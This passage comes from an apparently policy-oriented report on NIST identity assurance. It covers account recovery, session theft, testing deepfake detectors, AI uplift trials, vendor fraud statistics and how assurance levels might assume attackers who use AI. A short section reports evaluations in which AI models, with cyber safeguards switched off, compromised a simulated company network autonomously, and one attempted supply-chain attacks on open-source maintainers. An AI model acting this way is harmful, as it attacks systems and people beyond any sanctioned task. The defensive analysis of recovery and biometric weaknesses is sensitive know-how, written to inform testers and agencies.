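Its rules allow three kinds of recovery code. A saved code is a long random value that the user received earlier and kept offline. An issued code has at least six digits and goes to an address on record. It expires after 10 minutes if sent by text, 24 hours if sent by email, and 21 days if sent by post within the contiguous United States. The third kind goes to a trusted person the user has named, who passes it on to the user.

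| Account | What the user needs to recover it |
| --- | --- |
| AAL1, no identity proofing | One recovery code |
| AAL2 | Two codes of different kinds, or one code and a remaining authenticator, or repeated identity proofing |
| AAL3, proofed at IAL1 or IAL2 | The same as AAL2 |
| AAL3, proofed at IAL3 | A biometric match with the sample from the on-site session |

A code sent by text and another sent by email don't meet the requirement for two, because both are issued codes. This matters because NIST allows recovery codes to be sent by email, which it considers too weak for login codes.

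The third row has the largest consequences. Suppose the woman's account is at IAL2 and AAL3, with a key that cannot leave its chip. If she loses the key, she can recover the account by repeating the remote proofing she passed at enrolment, and so can an impostor who can pass it. NIST recommends that providers offer this route to everyone they have proofed. If the provider has kept her selfie or a good copy of her evidence, it may skip checking the evidence again and repeat only the step that ties her to it, which may be a selfie.

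During account recovery, an attacker who can't forge a signature in 165 million years may therefore encounter a biometric check that meets its requirement while accepting almost 7% of fakes. The face match no longer supplements a physical authenticator, because the authenticator is missing. Even at IAL3, recovery depends on a biometric match, and the recovery rules don't require it to take place on site.

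Every recovery triggers a notice to all the electronic addresses and phone numbers on the account and, for AAL3 accounts, to the postal address as well. This helps the owner discover fraud, but the rules set no minimum wait between recovery and use, so an impostor may have changed the payment details before the owner reads the notice.

Providers can reduce the risk by using recovery codes instead of repeating identity proofing, and by getting users to register a second authenticator so that fewer need recovery. After a documented risk analysis, they may also let their own staff restore access, though attackers can exploit this by impersonating users to the help desk.

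### Sessions, devices and users

After a login, the server gives the browser a session secret, usually in a cookie, so that the user doesn't have to sign a challenge for every page. Anyone who steals it can act as the user without the passkey. The timeouts limit this to 24 hours at AAL2, if the provider follows the recommendation, and 12 hours at AAL3. An emerging specification called device-bound session credentials would make the browser prove that it holds a key, so a copied cookie would be useless elsewhere. NIST mentions the specification but doesn't require it.

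A biometric also matters more at one point in an AAL2 session than at login. If the session has been idle too long but hasn't reached its overall time limit, the provider may accept the session secret plus either a password or a biometric. Someone who had stolen the session secret would then have to get past only the password or biometric check.

Malicious software on the user's device is harder to stop. It may be able to use a key it cannot read by passing the attacker's login requests to the authenticator. NIST recommends hardware authenticators that need a physical action, such as pressing a button. This prevents silent use, but the user may not know which login they are approving. Non-exportable keys mainly limit how long the damage lasts, because an attacker who can only misuse a key on the device loses access once the owner cleans or replaces the device, whereas a copied key works anywhere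 until the provider stops accepting it.

A phishing-resistant login also can't stop an attacker from persuading a user to do the wrong thing on the real site. If a caller with a cloned voice persuades the user to log in and change the bank details, the login is genuine. An attacker might instead trick the user into adding an authenticator that the attacker controls. NIST requires the codes that link a new device to expire within ten minutes and work only once, and the provider must notify the user. NIST has also stopped accepting logins in which the user just taps "approve" on a phone, because attackers sent repeated requests until tired users agreed.

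The same is true if somebody threatens her, or if she willingly hands over her authenticator. According to NIST, authentication can do "virtually nothing" to prevent attacks in which users collude. Signs of coercion or deception have to come from elsewhere, such as an unusual payment, and a delay can give her time to reconsider.

### AI that finds software flaws

None of these failures requires an attacker to break the cryptography, and most don't require AI. But passkeys depend on a lot of software, and AI can help attackers find and exploit flaws in it. For key-based logins, this kind of AI help matters most because it doesn't involve imitating anybody.

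In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which supports a true success rate above 78% with 95% confidence, but only for that network under those conditions. Its quickest run cost an estimated $50 in computing.

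The result bears most directly on login servers, since providers and agencies run theirs on company networks. An attacker who controls the server may not need to log in as anyone. Passkeys limit the damage if an attacker copies the server's records, because the server stores only public keys, which can't be used to sign anything. Apps that generate one-time codes are more exposed, because the server has to hold the same secret as the user's device. But even with passkeys, an attacker who can change the server's records could make it accept a different key. The test doesn't show how often a model would get that far on a network with active defenders.

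It says much less about **phones and browsers**, which are individual products that attackers have targeted for years, not networks assembled from many parts. Tests on real products are better evidence here. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded | GPT-6 Astra succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
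| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's success rate was at least double the other model's at every level except the highest, where neither model solved anything. Gooding, of the security company Socket, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model also found exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems on its own. A provider should therefore expect more attacks that run through the user's device. Success against networks or browsers is weak evidence about whether a model can extract a key from a security chip, which is a different task.

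Defenders can use the same abilities. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large vendors now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a month. A provider can install such fixes on its own servers, but it can't make the woman update her phone, which may be too old to receive updates. For public services, how long it takes to install a fix after its release may matter more than which side finds a flaw first.

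So far, attackers have mostly used AI to exploit familiar weaknesses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 but no new kinds of weakness, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that AI models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Passkeys remove one large source of such credentials, because a leaked password can't open an account that no longer accepts passwords. They are therefore a good defence against today's common AI-assisted attacks, even though they depend on software that AI may increasingly be able to break.

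### A strong login cannot repair a weak enrolment

An invented example shows where stronger logins help. A provider has 100,000 accounts. Impostors opened 100 of them, and each year attackers take over another 100 by phishing and 50 through account recovery.

| | Passwords and texted codes | Passkeys | Passkeys, after AI doubles impostors' success at proofing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened by impostors | 100 | 100 | 200 |
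| Taken over by phishing | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Taken over through recovery | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 151 | 301 |

Passkeys remove almost all the phishing, but no improvement to the login could bring the total below 150. The last column assumes that the provider recovers accounts by repeating identity proofing. Better imitation then increases both remaining kinds of fraud, and attackers end up controlling more accounts than they did with texted codes.

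Raising the accounts from AAL2 to AAL3 would hardly change the last column, because the 200 impostors would hold the stronger keys themselves. An agency worried about deepfakes has to strengthen enrolment, and also account recovery wherever recovery repeats the enrolment checks.

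## Testing the checks against attackers who use AI

An agency needs to know which checks fail against attackers who use AI, and how often, before it can strengthen enrolment and account recovery. Testers have five main ways to find out.

| Design | What the tester does | What it measures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed set | Shows every product the same kinds of fake | How products compare under equal conditions | Fakes newer than the set |
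| Refreshed set | Adds or replaces fakes at each round | How products cope with recent generators | Progress over time, unless some old fakes stay in |
| Adaptive red team | Lets skilled people attack with permission and change tactics | Whether a way in exists | How often ordinary attackers succeed |
| Comparison with and without AI | Gives AI to a random half of a group of similar people | How much AI adds | Attackers unlike the recruits, and later AI |
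| Fraud data | Counts attacks on a live service | What criminals actually try | Fraud that nobody notices |

### Fixed and refreshed sets of fakes

Certification relies on fixed test sets so that a certificate means the same thing for every product. However, vendors can prepare for a fixed set, as they can for the FIDO Alliance's test. Microsoft and Northwestern University have tried to prevent this with a licence. Biometric Update's *New Microsoft benchmark for evaluating deepfake detection prioritizes breadth* describes their collection of more than 50,000 real, AI-generated and manipulated samples, some of them altered to mislead detectors. Developers may use it to evaluate a detector but not to train one. The licence works only if developers comply with it, and the samples will become outdated even if they do.

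On 21 September 2026, DHS extended its Remote Identity Validation Rally to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, and opened applications in stages for document validation, selfie matching, attack detection and the sharing of deepfake data. Singal reports that the new round, RIVR-2, has harder data sets and a numerical benchmark for each kind of check, and that DHS intends to repeat the tests.

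Liveness and document checks need this testing more than face matching does. In Biometric Update's *US selfie biometrics test RIVR running*, Arun Vemury of DHS says these checks "have not had the historical benefit" of the US government testing that face recognition has received. Liveness products did far worse than face matching in the 2025 round, according to Biometric Update.

Refreshing the fakes makes it harder to compare one year with the next. Suppose a product missed 3% of fakes last year and misses 5% this year. It may have got worse, or the fakes may have got better. The tester can find out by running both versions of the product on both sets, as in this invented example:

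| Share of fakes missed | Last year's fakes | This year's fakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's version | 3% | 12% |
| This year's version | 2% | 5% |

The product improved against both sets, and the published rate rose only because the fakes improved more. To fill in the table, the tester has to keep the old fakes and a working copy of the old software. Many products run on the vendor's servers, so the old version may be gone unless the tester arranged to keep it.

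### Why old fakes flatter a detector

Detectors learn the flaws of particular generators, so a test with fakes from the same generators mostly measures how well a detector recognizes those flaws.

Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*. The team, from NEC and the University of Tokyo, built a detector for the remote identity checks that banks use. It compares the face in each video frame with the customer's registered portrait and looks for small shifts in identity from frame to frame. The researchers trained it and an earlier detector on a Korean data set with fakes from five methods, then tested both on people the detectors had not seen, first in the same data set and then in a different one.

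Within the same data set, the new detector beat the earlier one by only 1.5 points of AUC, which measures how well scores separate fakes from genuine recordings. On the other data set, its lead was 21.5 points. A buyer who saw only the first result would have thought the two detectors performed almost equally well. Although the other data set was unfamiliar, it consisted of face swaps, a type of fake that was well represented in the training data.

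Picture quality also affects detectors' accuracy. Amada and colleagues blurred and compressed images and added noise to imitate the poor cameras and connections that some applicants have. On unaltered images from an unfamiliar data set, their detector was less accurate than two rivals, but it lost less accuracy as the blur increased. The detector that does best on clean images in a laboratory may therefore not be the best one for a benefits agency.

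NIST's *GenAI* programme puts the loss of performance between academic tests and operational use at 45% to 50%, but doesn't say which measure of performance it used. If that measure were accuracy, a detector that was right 95% of the time in the laboratory would be right about half the time in use, which is no better than chance on equal numbers of real and fake samples. The figure also combines several causes, including new generators, compression and bad lighting, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss comes from newer AI.

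In response, NIST is building a harder test, *Deepfakes 2026*. Its researchers select difficult synthetic images, alter them to mislead detectors, and keep the ones that people still find realistic. Because the test leaves out easy fakes, a detector will probably score worse on it than against everyday fraud. The test is more useful for judging how a detector would do against a determined attacker.

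Testers can also train a detector only on fakes from generators that existed before a certain date, test it on fakes from later ones, and report a miss rate for each age group. Suppose a detector misses 2% of the fakes from generators more than a year old, 6% from those about six months old and 20% from last month's. If these groups make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the test set, the average miss rate is 4.6%, even though an attacker with a new tool gets through one time in five.

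Relying parties can already ask for the miss rates that NIST requires providers to record. An agency could ask for those rates broken down by the age of the generator that made the fakes, which would take the provider little extra work if it knows where its test fakes came from.

Another question is how fast a detector recovers after a new generator appears. The *DRAFT Fall 2026 Agenda* (2026) of CITER, a biometrics research centre shared by several US universities, lists a project on teaching detectors to recognise new AI-generated media from a few examples. If that works, when a product was last updated may matter more than when it was certified.

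### Red teams that adapt

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission and changes tactics when an attack fails. NIST recommends that providers periodically use independent testing, such as red teaming, to check their fraud defences. The recommendation sets no interval or minimum effort and doesn't mention AI, so a provider could follow it with a week of red teaming that uses no AI-generated faces.

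A red team that adapts its attacks can find weaknesses that a fixed test set would miss, as Kim and colleagues did in face matchers with very low false match rates. A red team's success shows that people with the same skill, time and access can get in, but not how many criminals would find the same weakness. A failure is even harder to interpret, because a better team might have succeeded.

How informative the result is therefore depends on the conditions under which the team worked. A useful report states which AI systems the team had, how long it worked, how many attempts it made and whether it could see scores or only a yes or no. The team should also be free to choose its route. If it may attack only the selfie check, it can't discover that the help desk or account recovery is easier to get past.

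Red teams can also use AI agents to submit hundreds of applications, which tests the checks that look for many applications from the same devices or addresses. Laboratory tests rarely trigger these checks because they present one fake at a time. From the agents' attempts, the provider learns how many fakes passed and how many attempts it took before anyone noticed.

NIST has tried a slower form of adaptation, in which some teams generate content and others try to detect it. Awad, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Discriminators*, expect lessons from both sides to guide later research. The attackers adapt between rounds, not during an attack, which keeps the results comparable but gives the attackers far fewer chances to learn. NIST scheduled challenges on text and on image watermarks for October 2026. It listed the image and audio rounds, which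 matter more for identity checks, as still to come.

NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes a separate programme for forensic laboratories, the Forensics Deepfake Evaluation. The US government's AI Action Plan suggests turning it into a guideline and a voluntary benchmark, and NIST's slides on the programme call for recurring evaluations and upgraded data. A method that does well in forensics may be no use to a provider, because an analyst can spend hours on one video that matters in court, while an enrolment check has seconds.

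### Comparing attackers with and without AI

Testing a check with AI-made fakes can show that the fakes pass, but not how much AI helped the attacker. If a deepfake and a printed photo each get past a selfie check 10% of the time, AI hasn't made that check weaker. To measure how much AI helps, researchers recruit people with similar skills, give AI to a random half and compare the two groups' results. They call the difference **uplift**.

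The most detailed published trials of uplift are in biology, where the worry is that AI could help untrained people acquire dangerous skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in summer 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them first had four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models of the time plus the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

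Participants worked on five laboratory tasks without human guidance. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers blocked AI systems on the internet group's devices and network, and blocked email and messaging for everyone so that nobody could get outside help. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI. The team registered its hypotheses and main measure in advance, so it could not choose a flattering measure later.

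The main measure was how many people completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did, a difference well within chance. AI still seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and AI users took about six days less on average. This was the clearest result among several tasks, so some of it may be luck. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

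AI gave a larger advantage on computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one set of virology questions, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277.

An attack on an identity check involves both computer work, such as generating a video, and manual skill, such as making a convincing plastic card. The larger uplift may be the better guide to the computer work. Neither figure can replace a trial of identity fraud, and AI has improved greatly since mid-2025. The biology trials are more useful as examples of how to run such a trial.

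The group without AI may be the hardest part of an identity trial to design. Hong and colleagues could block a short list of services, but four people in their internet group still reported occasional use of AI. Ordinary photo and video editors now often include generative features. If testers allow these editors, the comparison understates what AI adds. If they forbid them, the control group may be worse equipped than real fraudsters were even a few years ago. Testers could add a third group, with ordinary consumer editors but no specialised AI, to see how much this choice matters.

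### How many attempts a comparison needs

Small tests often can't show whether AI made a difference. Suppose attackers without AI get past a check 7% of the time and attackers with AI 15% of the time. The number of independent attempts that each group needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 7% and 15%, the bracket is 0.0651 + 0.1275 = 0.1926, and the squared difference is 0.0064. The formula then gives 7.84 × 0.1926 ÷ 0.0064, or about 236 attempts per group.

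| Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Attempts per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 30% | 41 |
| 7% | 15% | 236 |
| 7% | 10% | 1,352 |

The formula is only approximate in the first row, where the group without AI would have about three successes. The last row matters more for a provider. A rise from 7% to 10% would mean over 40% more successful impostors, but most laboratory tests are too small to detect it. Even if the rate rose to 15%, a test with 150 attempts in each group would miss the difference about 40% of the time. The FIDO Alliance makes 150 attempts with each kind of fake.

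All these figures are valid only if the attempts are independent, and repeated showings of the same fake are not. A correlation measures how closely the repeated results agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If each fake is shown ten times, the tester has to multiply the number of attempts by 1 + 9 × the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, so 236 attempts become about 874, which takes 88 different fakes per group. At a correlation of 1, the tester needs 236 different fakes per group.

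The same applies to the people who carry out the attacks. If one skilled person makes all 236 attempts with AI and another makes all 236 without it, the test can't separate the effect of AI from the differences between those two people. Ten attempts each from 88 people per group would give much better evidence but would be far more expensive.

The formula also helps interpret the trial by Hong and colleagues. With 76 people per group and a success rate of 6.6% without AI, the trial could reliably have detected only a rise to about 22% or higher, more than triple. Its main result is good evidence against an enormous effect of the AI of that time on completing the whole sequence, but little evidence for or against a moderate one. The researchers sensibly also measured intermediate steps, which more people reached. People with AI got at least as far as those without it in 21 of the 22 steps.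 Testers of identity checks could likewise record whether an attacker got past each of the document check, the selfie and the confirmation code, since few will get past all three.

### What to record besides the success rate

Success rates can point in the wrong direction when AI makes attempts cheap, as in this invented example:

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | 40 hours | 4 hours |
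| Time per attempt | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Success rate | 15% | 7% |
| Attempts for ten successes, on average | 67 | 143 |
| Total time for ten successes | 73 hours | 6 hours |

With AI, the attackers need less than a tenth of the time to succeed, but their success rate is less than half as high, so they need 143 attempts instead of 67. If the provider blocks each stolen identity after one failure, they also need 143 identities. Reporting attempts, time and success rate together lets a provider see which limit would hinder the attacker most.

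Time and skill also feed directly into attack-potential scores, which otherwise depend on an evaluator's judgement. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) includes the kind of measurements that would help. Its main subject, who was also the researcher, had a background in systems engineering but no hacking experience, and used an AI tool to attempt five challenges from a security competition. The study compares the subject's time, attempts and time per attempt with those of other competitors. The subject solved four of the five challenges, and three of the four competitors who tried the fifth also failed to solve it. One person's results can't show how much AI helps people in general.

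If half of the attackers never succeed, the average time of the successful half makes the attack look quicker than it is. Hong and colleagues instead plotted the share of people who had succeeded by each day of the trial, which also accounts for those who failed. Cost should include computing as well as labour, especially when an agent does most of the work.

Testers should also report the name and version of the AI and the date of the test, because the same test may give a different answer a year later. They should state whether the model's safeguards were on. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so their result describes what the models could do rather than what a member of the public could get from them. A test of identity checks with safeguards on would represent a casual fraudster, while one with safeguards off would come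 closer to someone who runs a downloaded model that has none. The report should also give the share of genuine users that the product rejected at the same setting.

### What fraud data can and cannot show

Only live services provide evidence of what criminals really do, but most of the widely reported figures come from companies that sell protection against them. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports that Shufti, an identity company, projects a 495% rise in one year. Shufti bases this projection on fraud attempts in its own data, which outsiders can't check.

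A vendor can count only the fakes it catches, so the trend in its count doesn't show whether successful fraud is rising or falling. Suppose attackers try 10,000 deepfakes in each of two years, and the vendor's detector improves from catching 20% to catching 60%. The count rises 200%, from 2,000 to 6,000, although attackers make the same number of attempts and half as many succeed. If instead generators improve and the detector doesn't, the count falls while more impostors get in.

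The mix of customers also affects the count. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering and Injection Attacks on the Rise* explains that the company's annual report uses verifications from its own service between September 2024 and September 2025. The sample is large, because Entrust processes millions of verifications a year in 195 countries. But if it signs up several cryptocurrency exchanges in one year, fraud in its data could rise without any change elsewhere.

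Vendors may also mean different things by "deepfake". One may count only generated video, while another includes edited photos. Singal (2026), in *Beyond ‘deepfake’*, reports that researchers from the identity company Persona and the University at Buffalo have published a taxonomy of selfie fraud to give the industry a common vocabulary. If vendors adopted it, readers could compare their categories but still couldn't verify their counts.

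Providers have better data than they publish. NIST requires them to give victims a way to report fraud, investigate those reports, and tell relying parties about suspected and confirmed cases. It recommends that relying parties send back the results of their investigations. For example, a benefits agency learns that an account was fraudulent when the real claimant complains, and the provider can use that information to find out which check failed. The proofing rules require providers to publish biometric test results but not fraud counts.

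An agency can estimate how much fraud it misses by comparing two ways of finding it, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose complaints from victims reveal 60 fraudulent accounts, and a separate analysis of devices reveals 40, including 12 of the same accounts. The device analysis therefore found 20% of the accounts that victims reported. If it finds 20% of all fraud, the total is 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200 accounts. Together the two methods found 88, so about 112 remain undetected. This works only if the two methods are independent. If both tend to find the clumsiest fraudsters, the true total is higher, and fraudsters who use AI skillfully are likely to be among those missed.

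A random audit avoids that assumption. The agency picks accepted accounts at random and checks each one thoroughly, for instance by contacting the issuing office or asking the holder to visit. If it finds no impostors among 1,000 accounts, the true rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. A service with 100,000 accounts could still have up to 300 impostors. The audit also burdens honest people, and account holders who don't respond may be impostors or may have moved house.

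Even after confirming a case, the provider may not know whether the impostor used AI. To find out, it needs the original selfie or video to re-examine with a newer detector. Keeping these recordings longer would improve the evidence on AI fraud, but a collection of faces and licences is also a target for thieves. NIST requires providers to document how long they keep biometric data and to get consent for its use, and longer retention would have to meet those requirements.

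### Names, consent and how much to publish

Because DHS has so far published rally results under aliases, buyers mostly know about vendors that did well and chose to say so. Incode, for example, announced that it was one of five vendors whose selfie matching met the department's goals. For the earlier document tests, DHS did not release the full results even anonymously, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T invites applications for ID document authenticity track of RIVR*.

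Singal reports that DHS plans to name vendors in the third rally, RIVR-3. That would make the results much more useful to an agency choosing a provider. It may also discourage weak vendors from entering, since participation is voluntary. The published scores would then make the market as a whole look better than it is, though a buyer could reasonably ask a missing vendor why it stayed away.

Consent limits what testers can do with faces. NIST requires providers to make participation voluntary when they test biometrics on real users, and to give notice and get consent before using subscribers' documents or images to test document checks. Researchers can instead pay people to take part, as the organisers of the DeepFake Detection Challenge did with 3,426 actors. Volunteers who agree to be photographed may be less willing to let a laboratory make fakes of them, and those who do agree may not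 resemble the people who use a public service.

NIST's *Deepfakes 2026* avoids the problem by starting from AI-generated faces that belong to nobody. Testers can swap and alter them without impersonating anyone. But these faces can't serve as the genuine images in a test of an identity check, because a detector would be right to flag them as AI-generated. Testers still need real people to measure how often a check rejects honest applicants.

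A red team that attacks a live service needs permission from the provider and the people whose identities it uses. It also has to label its attempts so that they don't end up in the provider's fraud statistics or in a volunteer's credit history.

Buyers can't judge a result if too little is published, but publishing a working method would help criminals. Research centres often keep the details private. For example, CITER holds the technical presentations at its autumn 2026 review under a non-disclosure agreement. A report can be useful without describing the method if it gives the class of attack, the number of attempts and successes, the effort involved, and the date. Ngan and colleagues went further by disclosing attack types afterwards, but only those that several developers could already detect well.

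That rule protects the public but hides the attacks that work best, which buyers most need to know about. Naming products in the results would worsen this conflict, because fraudsters could use a table of which fakes beat each product to choose their attacks. DHS could reduce the risk by first giving vendors the details and a deadline to fix the weakness, then publishing the original result next to a retest. The delay would have to be short, since agencies would keep using the vulnerable product in the meantime.

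## Whether assurance levels should assume attackers with AI

Even after a test shows that a check no longer stops attackers who use AI, providers may keep using it until the rules change. NIST has withdrawn or downgraded several methods, and those cases suggest how long a change takes.

### How methods lost their standing

For years, federal agencies verified applicants with questions drawn from their credit files, assuming that only the real person would know the answers. Data breaches undermined that assumption. *Data Protection* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites two breaches at the federal personnel office that affected about 22.1 million people and were announced in 2015. NIST's June 2017 edition of its identity guidelines then effectively barred the questions for sensitive services. The breach at the credit bureau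 Equifax, which exposed records of at least 145.5 million people, became public only after that edition came out.

Agencies took much longer than NIST to move away from the questions. In 2019, GAO found that only two of the six agencies it reviewed had stopped relying on them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services had no plan to stop, because its parent department doubted that the alternatives were feasible for the people it serves. Other officials cited high costs and applicants without mobile phones. The department produced a plan in October 2023, more than six years after NIST's rule. The 2025 edition bars the questions for identity verification at every level, though NIST still lets providers use them in fraud management.

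NIST restricted text-message codes in 2017 but still accepts them at AAL2. Phishing defeats these codes, and a criminal can get a phone company to move the victim's number to another phone. Neither attack needs AI. Organisations that use the codes must acknowledge that the risks will probably grow, but NIST considers restricted methods necessary for some public services.

NIST's final guidelines of July 2025 ban voice comparison for login. In early 2023, one journalist used an AI-generated voice to get into their own bank account, and another fooled an Australian government agency's voice system. EPIC (2023), a privacy group writing jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union, told NIST about both cases that April and asked it to steer agencies away from voiceprints. The biometrics rules in NIST's August 2024 draft had no such ban. NIST gives no reason next to the final rule, so the link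 to these cases is likely but not certain. The volume on identity proofing still lists voiceprints among the characteristics that a provider may compare automatically.

Requirements can also arrive late. Pomcor's *Comments on the Recommended Use of Biometrics* (2017) urged NIST to make liveness checks mandatory immediately, rather than in a future edition as the draft proposed. NIST first required them for face login in 2025.

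| Method | Early public warning | NIST's response | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge questions | Breaches announced in 2015 | Barred for sensitive services in 2017, for all identity verification in 2025 | 2 years to the first rule, 8 to a CMS plan |
| Text-message codes | Before 2017 | Restricted in 2017, still allowed | No end date |
| Voice comparison at login | Journalists' tests in early 2023 | Barred in July 2025 | Over 2 years |
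| Face login without a liveness check | Pomcor's comment in March 2017 | Barred in July 2025 | 8 years |

The delays seem to depend more on how many people used a method than on how strong the evidence against it was. EPIC noted that voiceprints played no role in most federal identity proofing, so a ban disrupted agencies little. Knowledge questions and text codes served millions of people, some of whom had no easy alternative. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but if it holds, action on the selfie check could also be slow, because it has many users, even though it is exposed to AI.

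### How old a valid certificate can be

The 2017 edition of NIST's identity guidelines lasted eight years. *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4* (2025), a set of NIST slides, dates the first call for comments on its replacement to June 2020 and the two drafts to December 2022 and August 2024. The drafts drew nearly 6,000 comments. In the 11 months after the second draft, NIST halved the limit on accepted fakes and added protections against deepfakes and injection. So NIST can make large changes quickly while a draft is open, but it can take years to open one.

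It can also make changes faster by issuing a supplement between editions, as it did in 2024 to accept synced passkeys. That supplement gave agencies an extra option, but one that withdrew a method would force providers and their users to change.

New rules also take time to reach providers. NIST sets no deadline for federal agencies, but Chopard's *Kantara Initiative's Plans for 800-63 Revision 4* notes that a standing White House budget office policy gives them one year from publication. Chopard directs Kantara, which certifies identity providers against NIST's guidelines. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Kantara published its criteria for proofing in March 2026 and those for login by that summer, but was still writing the criteria for how providers pass results to relying parties.

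Providers certified under the 2017 rules don't have to change until their next three-yearly assessment. Even then, Kantara encourages but doesn't require them to move to the new proofing criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara publishes Service Assessment Criteria for Identity Assurance Framework*.

A provider certified in February 2026, a month before the new criteria appeared, could keep its certificate until February 2029. The certificate would rest on rules from June 2017, by then more than 11 years old. Those rules lack the controls on injected and forged media that NIST added in 2025, so an agency could not tell from the certificate whether the provider can stop deepfakes that bypass the camera. The provider may have good defences, but the agency would have to ask for separate evidence. Kantara Initiative (2023) describes an annual review of its criteria, but these restate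 NIST's requirements, so the review can't be expected to add a type of attacker that NIST left out.

Attack tools change so quickly that a useful check can become useless before a certificate expires. Asking people to cover part of their face worked well against face swaps from around 2022, but in the 2026 test by Firc and colleagues it made one program's fakes harder to detect. In 2024, ID.me expected the tools that helped its agents spot deepfakes to stop working within months.

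### Four ways to write the attacker into a level

**Ignore the tool.** NIST now takes this approach for proofing, with controls for each threat whether or not the attacker uses AI.

One option is to name the grade of attacker that each level must resist. The EU does this for logins, where a "substantial" mechanism must resist attackers of moderate potential. In *Brief comments on 63B-4*, Bringer (2024) wanted NIST to move in this direction for biometrics. He argued that tests with a fixed procedure miss weaknesses in the best products, and asked for security evaluations in which the evaluator actively looks for them. NIST's final text recommends such evaluations but doesn't require them, and doesn't tie any level to a grade.

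Assurance levels could require signed evidence. AAL3 already works this way for login, because it requires a key that can't leave its hardware. For proofing at IAL2, NIST's slides list signed digital evidence as only one of three routes. EPIC and the ACLU asked NIST to assess Verifiable Credentials, a web standard for signed digital documents, partly because it can let people prove one fact, such as being over 21, without revealing others. The two groups also wanted agencies to be required to offer several ways to prove identity, so signed evidence could not be the only one.

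**Ratings should expire.** The EU will require new tests every two years for some providers' protections against injected video. Vendors also want more independent testing. iProov (2025) advises buyers to ask for proof from accredited laboratories, and FaceTec asked NIST to require certification against injected deepfakes. FaceTec also tests its product continuously by offering up to $600,000 to anyone who breaks it, and reports more than 150,000 failed attacks. That number is weak evidence of the attackers' skill, and a criminal with a working method might earn more by keeping it secret.

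| Option | What keeps it current | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the tool | Nothing, for checks that judge appearance | The same level gives less protection as fakes improve |
| Name a grade | Evaluators rescore attacks as they become easier | Nobody has agreed how to score AI |
| Require signed evidence | Better imitation doesn't help against a signature | Many people have no signed document |
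| Make ratings expire | Each new test | Cost, and attacks that appear between tests |

These options can be combined. A level could specify a moderate attacker, accept signed evidence without further tests of appearance, and require yearly retesting of any check that judges a face. Expiry matters most for tests against generated media. Printed-photo attacks have changed little in five years, so tests against them can stay valid for longer.

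Vendors tend to recommend what they sell. FaceTec (2023) asked NIST to require liveness-checked biometrics for login at AAL2 and AAL3, almost the reverse of EPIC and the ACLU's request for less remote collection of biometrics. Vendors' commercial interest is a reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them, and NIST did adopt ID.me's request for mandatory analysis of video calls.

### Whether a level may count on an unskilled attacker

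The main argument for assuming that attackers have AI is that designers shouldn't rely on attackers being unable to do what software can do for them. NIST already follows this principle for login codes. It allows at most 100 failed attempts in a row, partly because 100 guesses at a six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The limit makes sense only if an attacker can make many guesses, and NIST sets it without considering whether the attacker can write a script.

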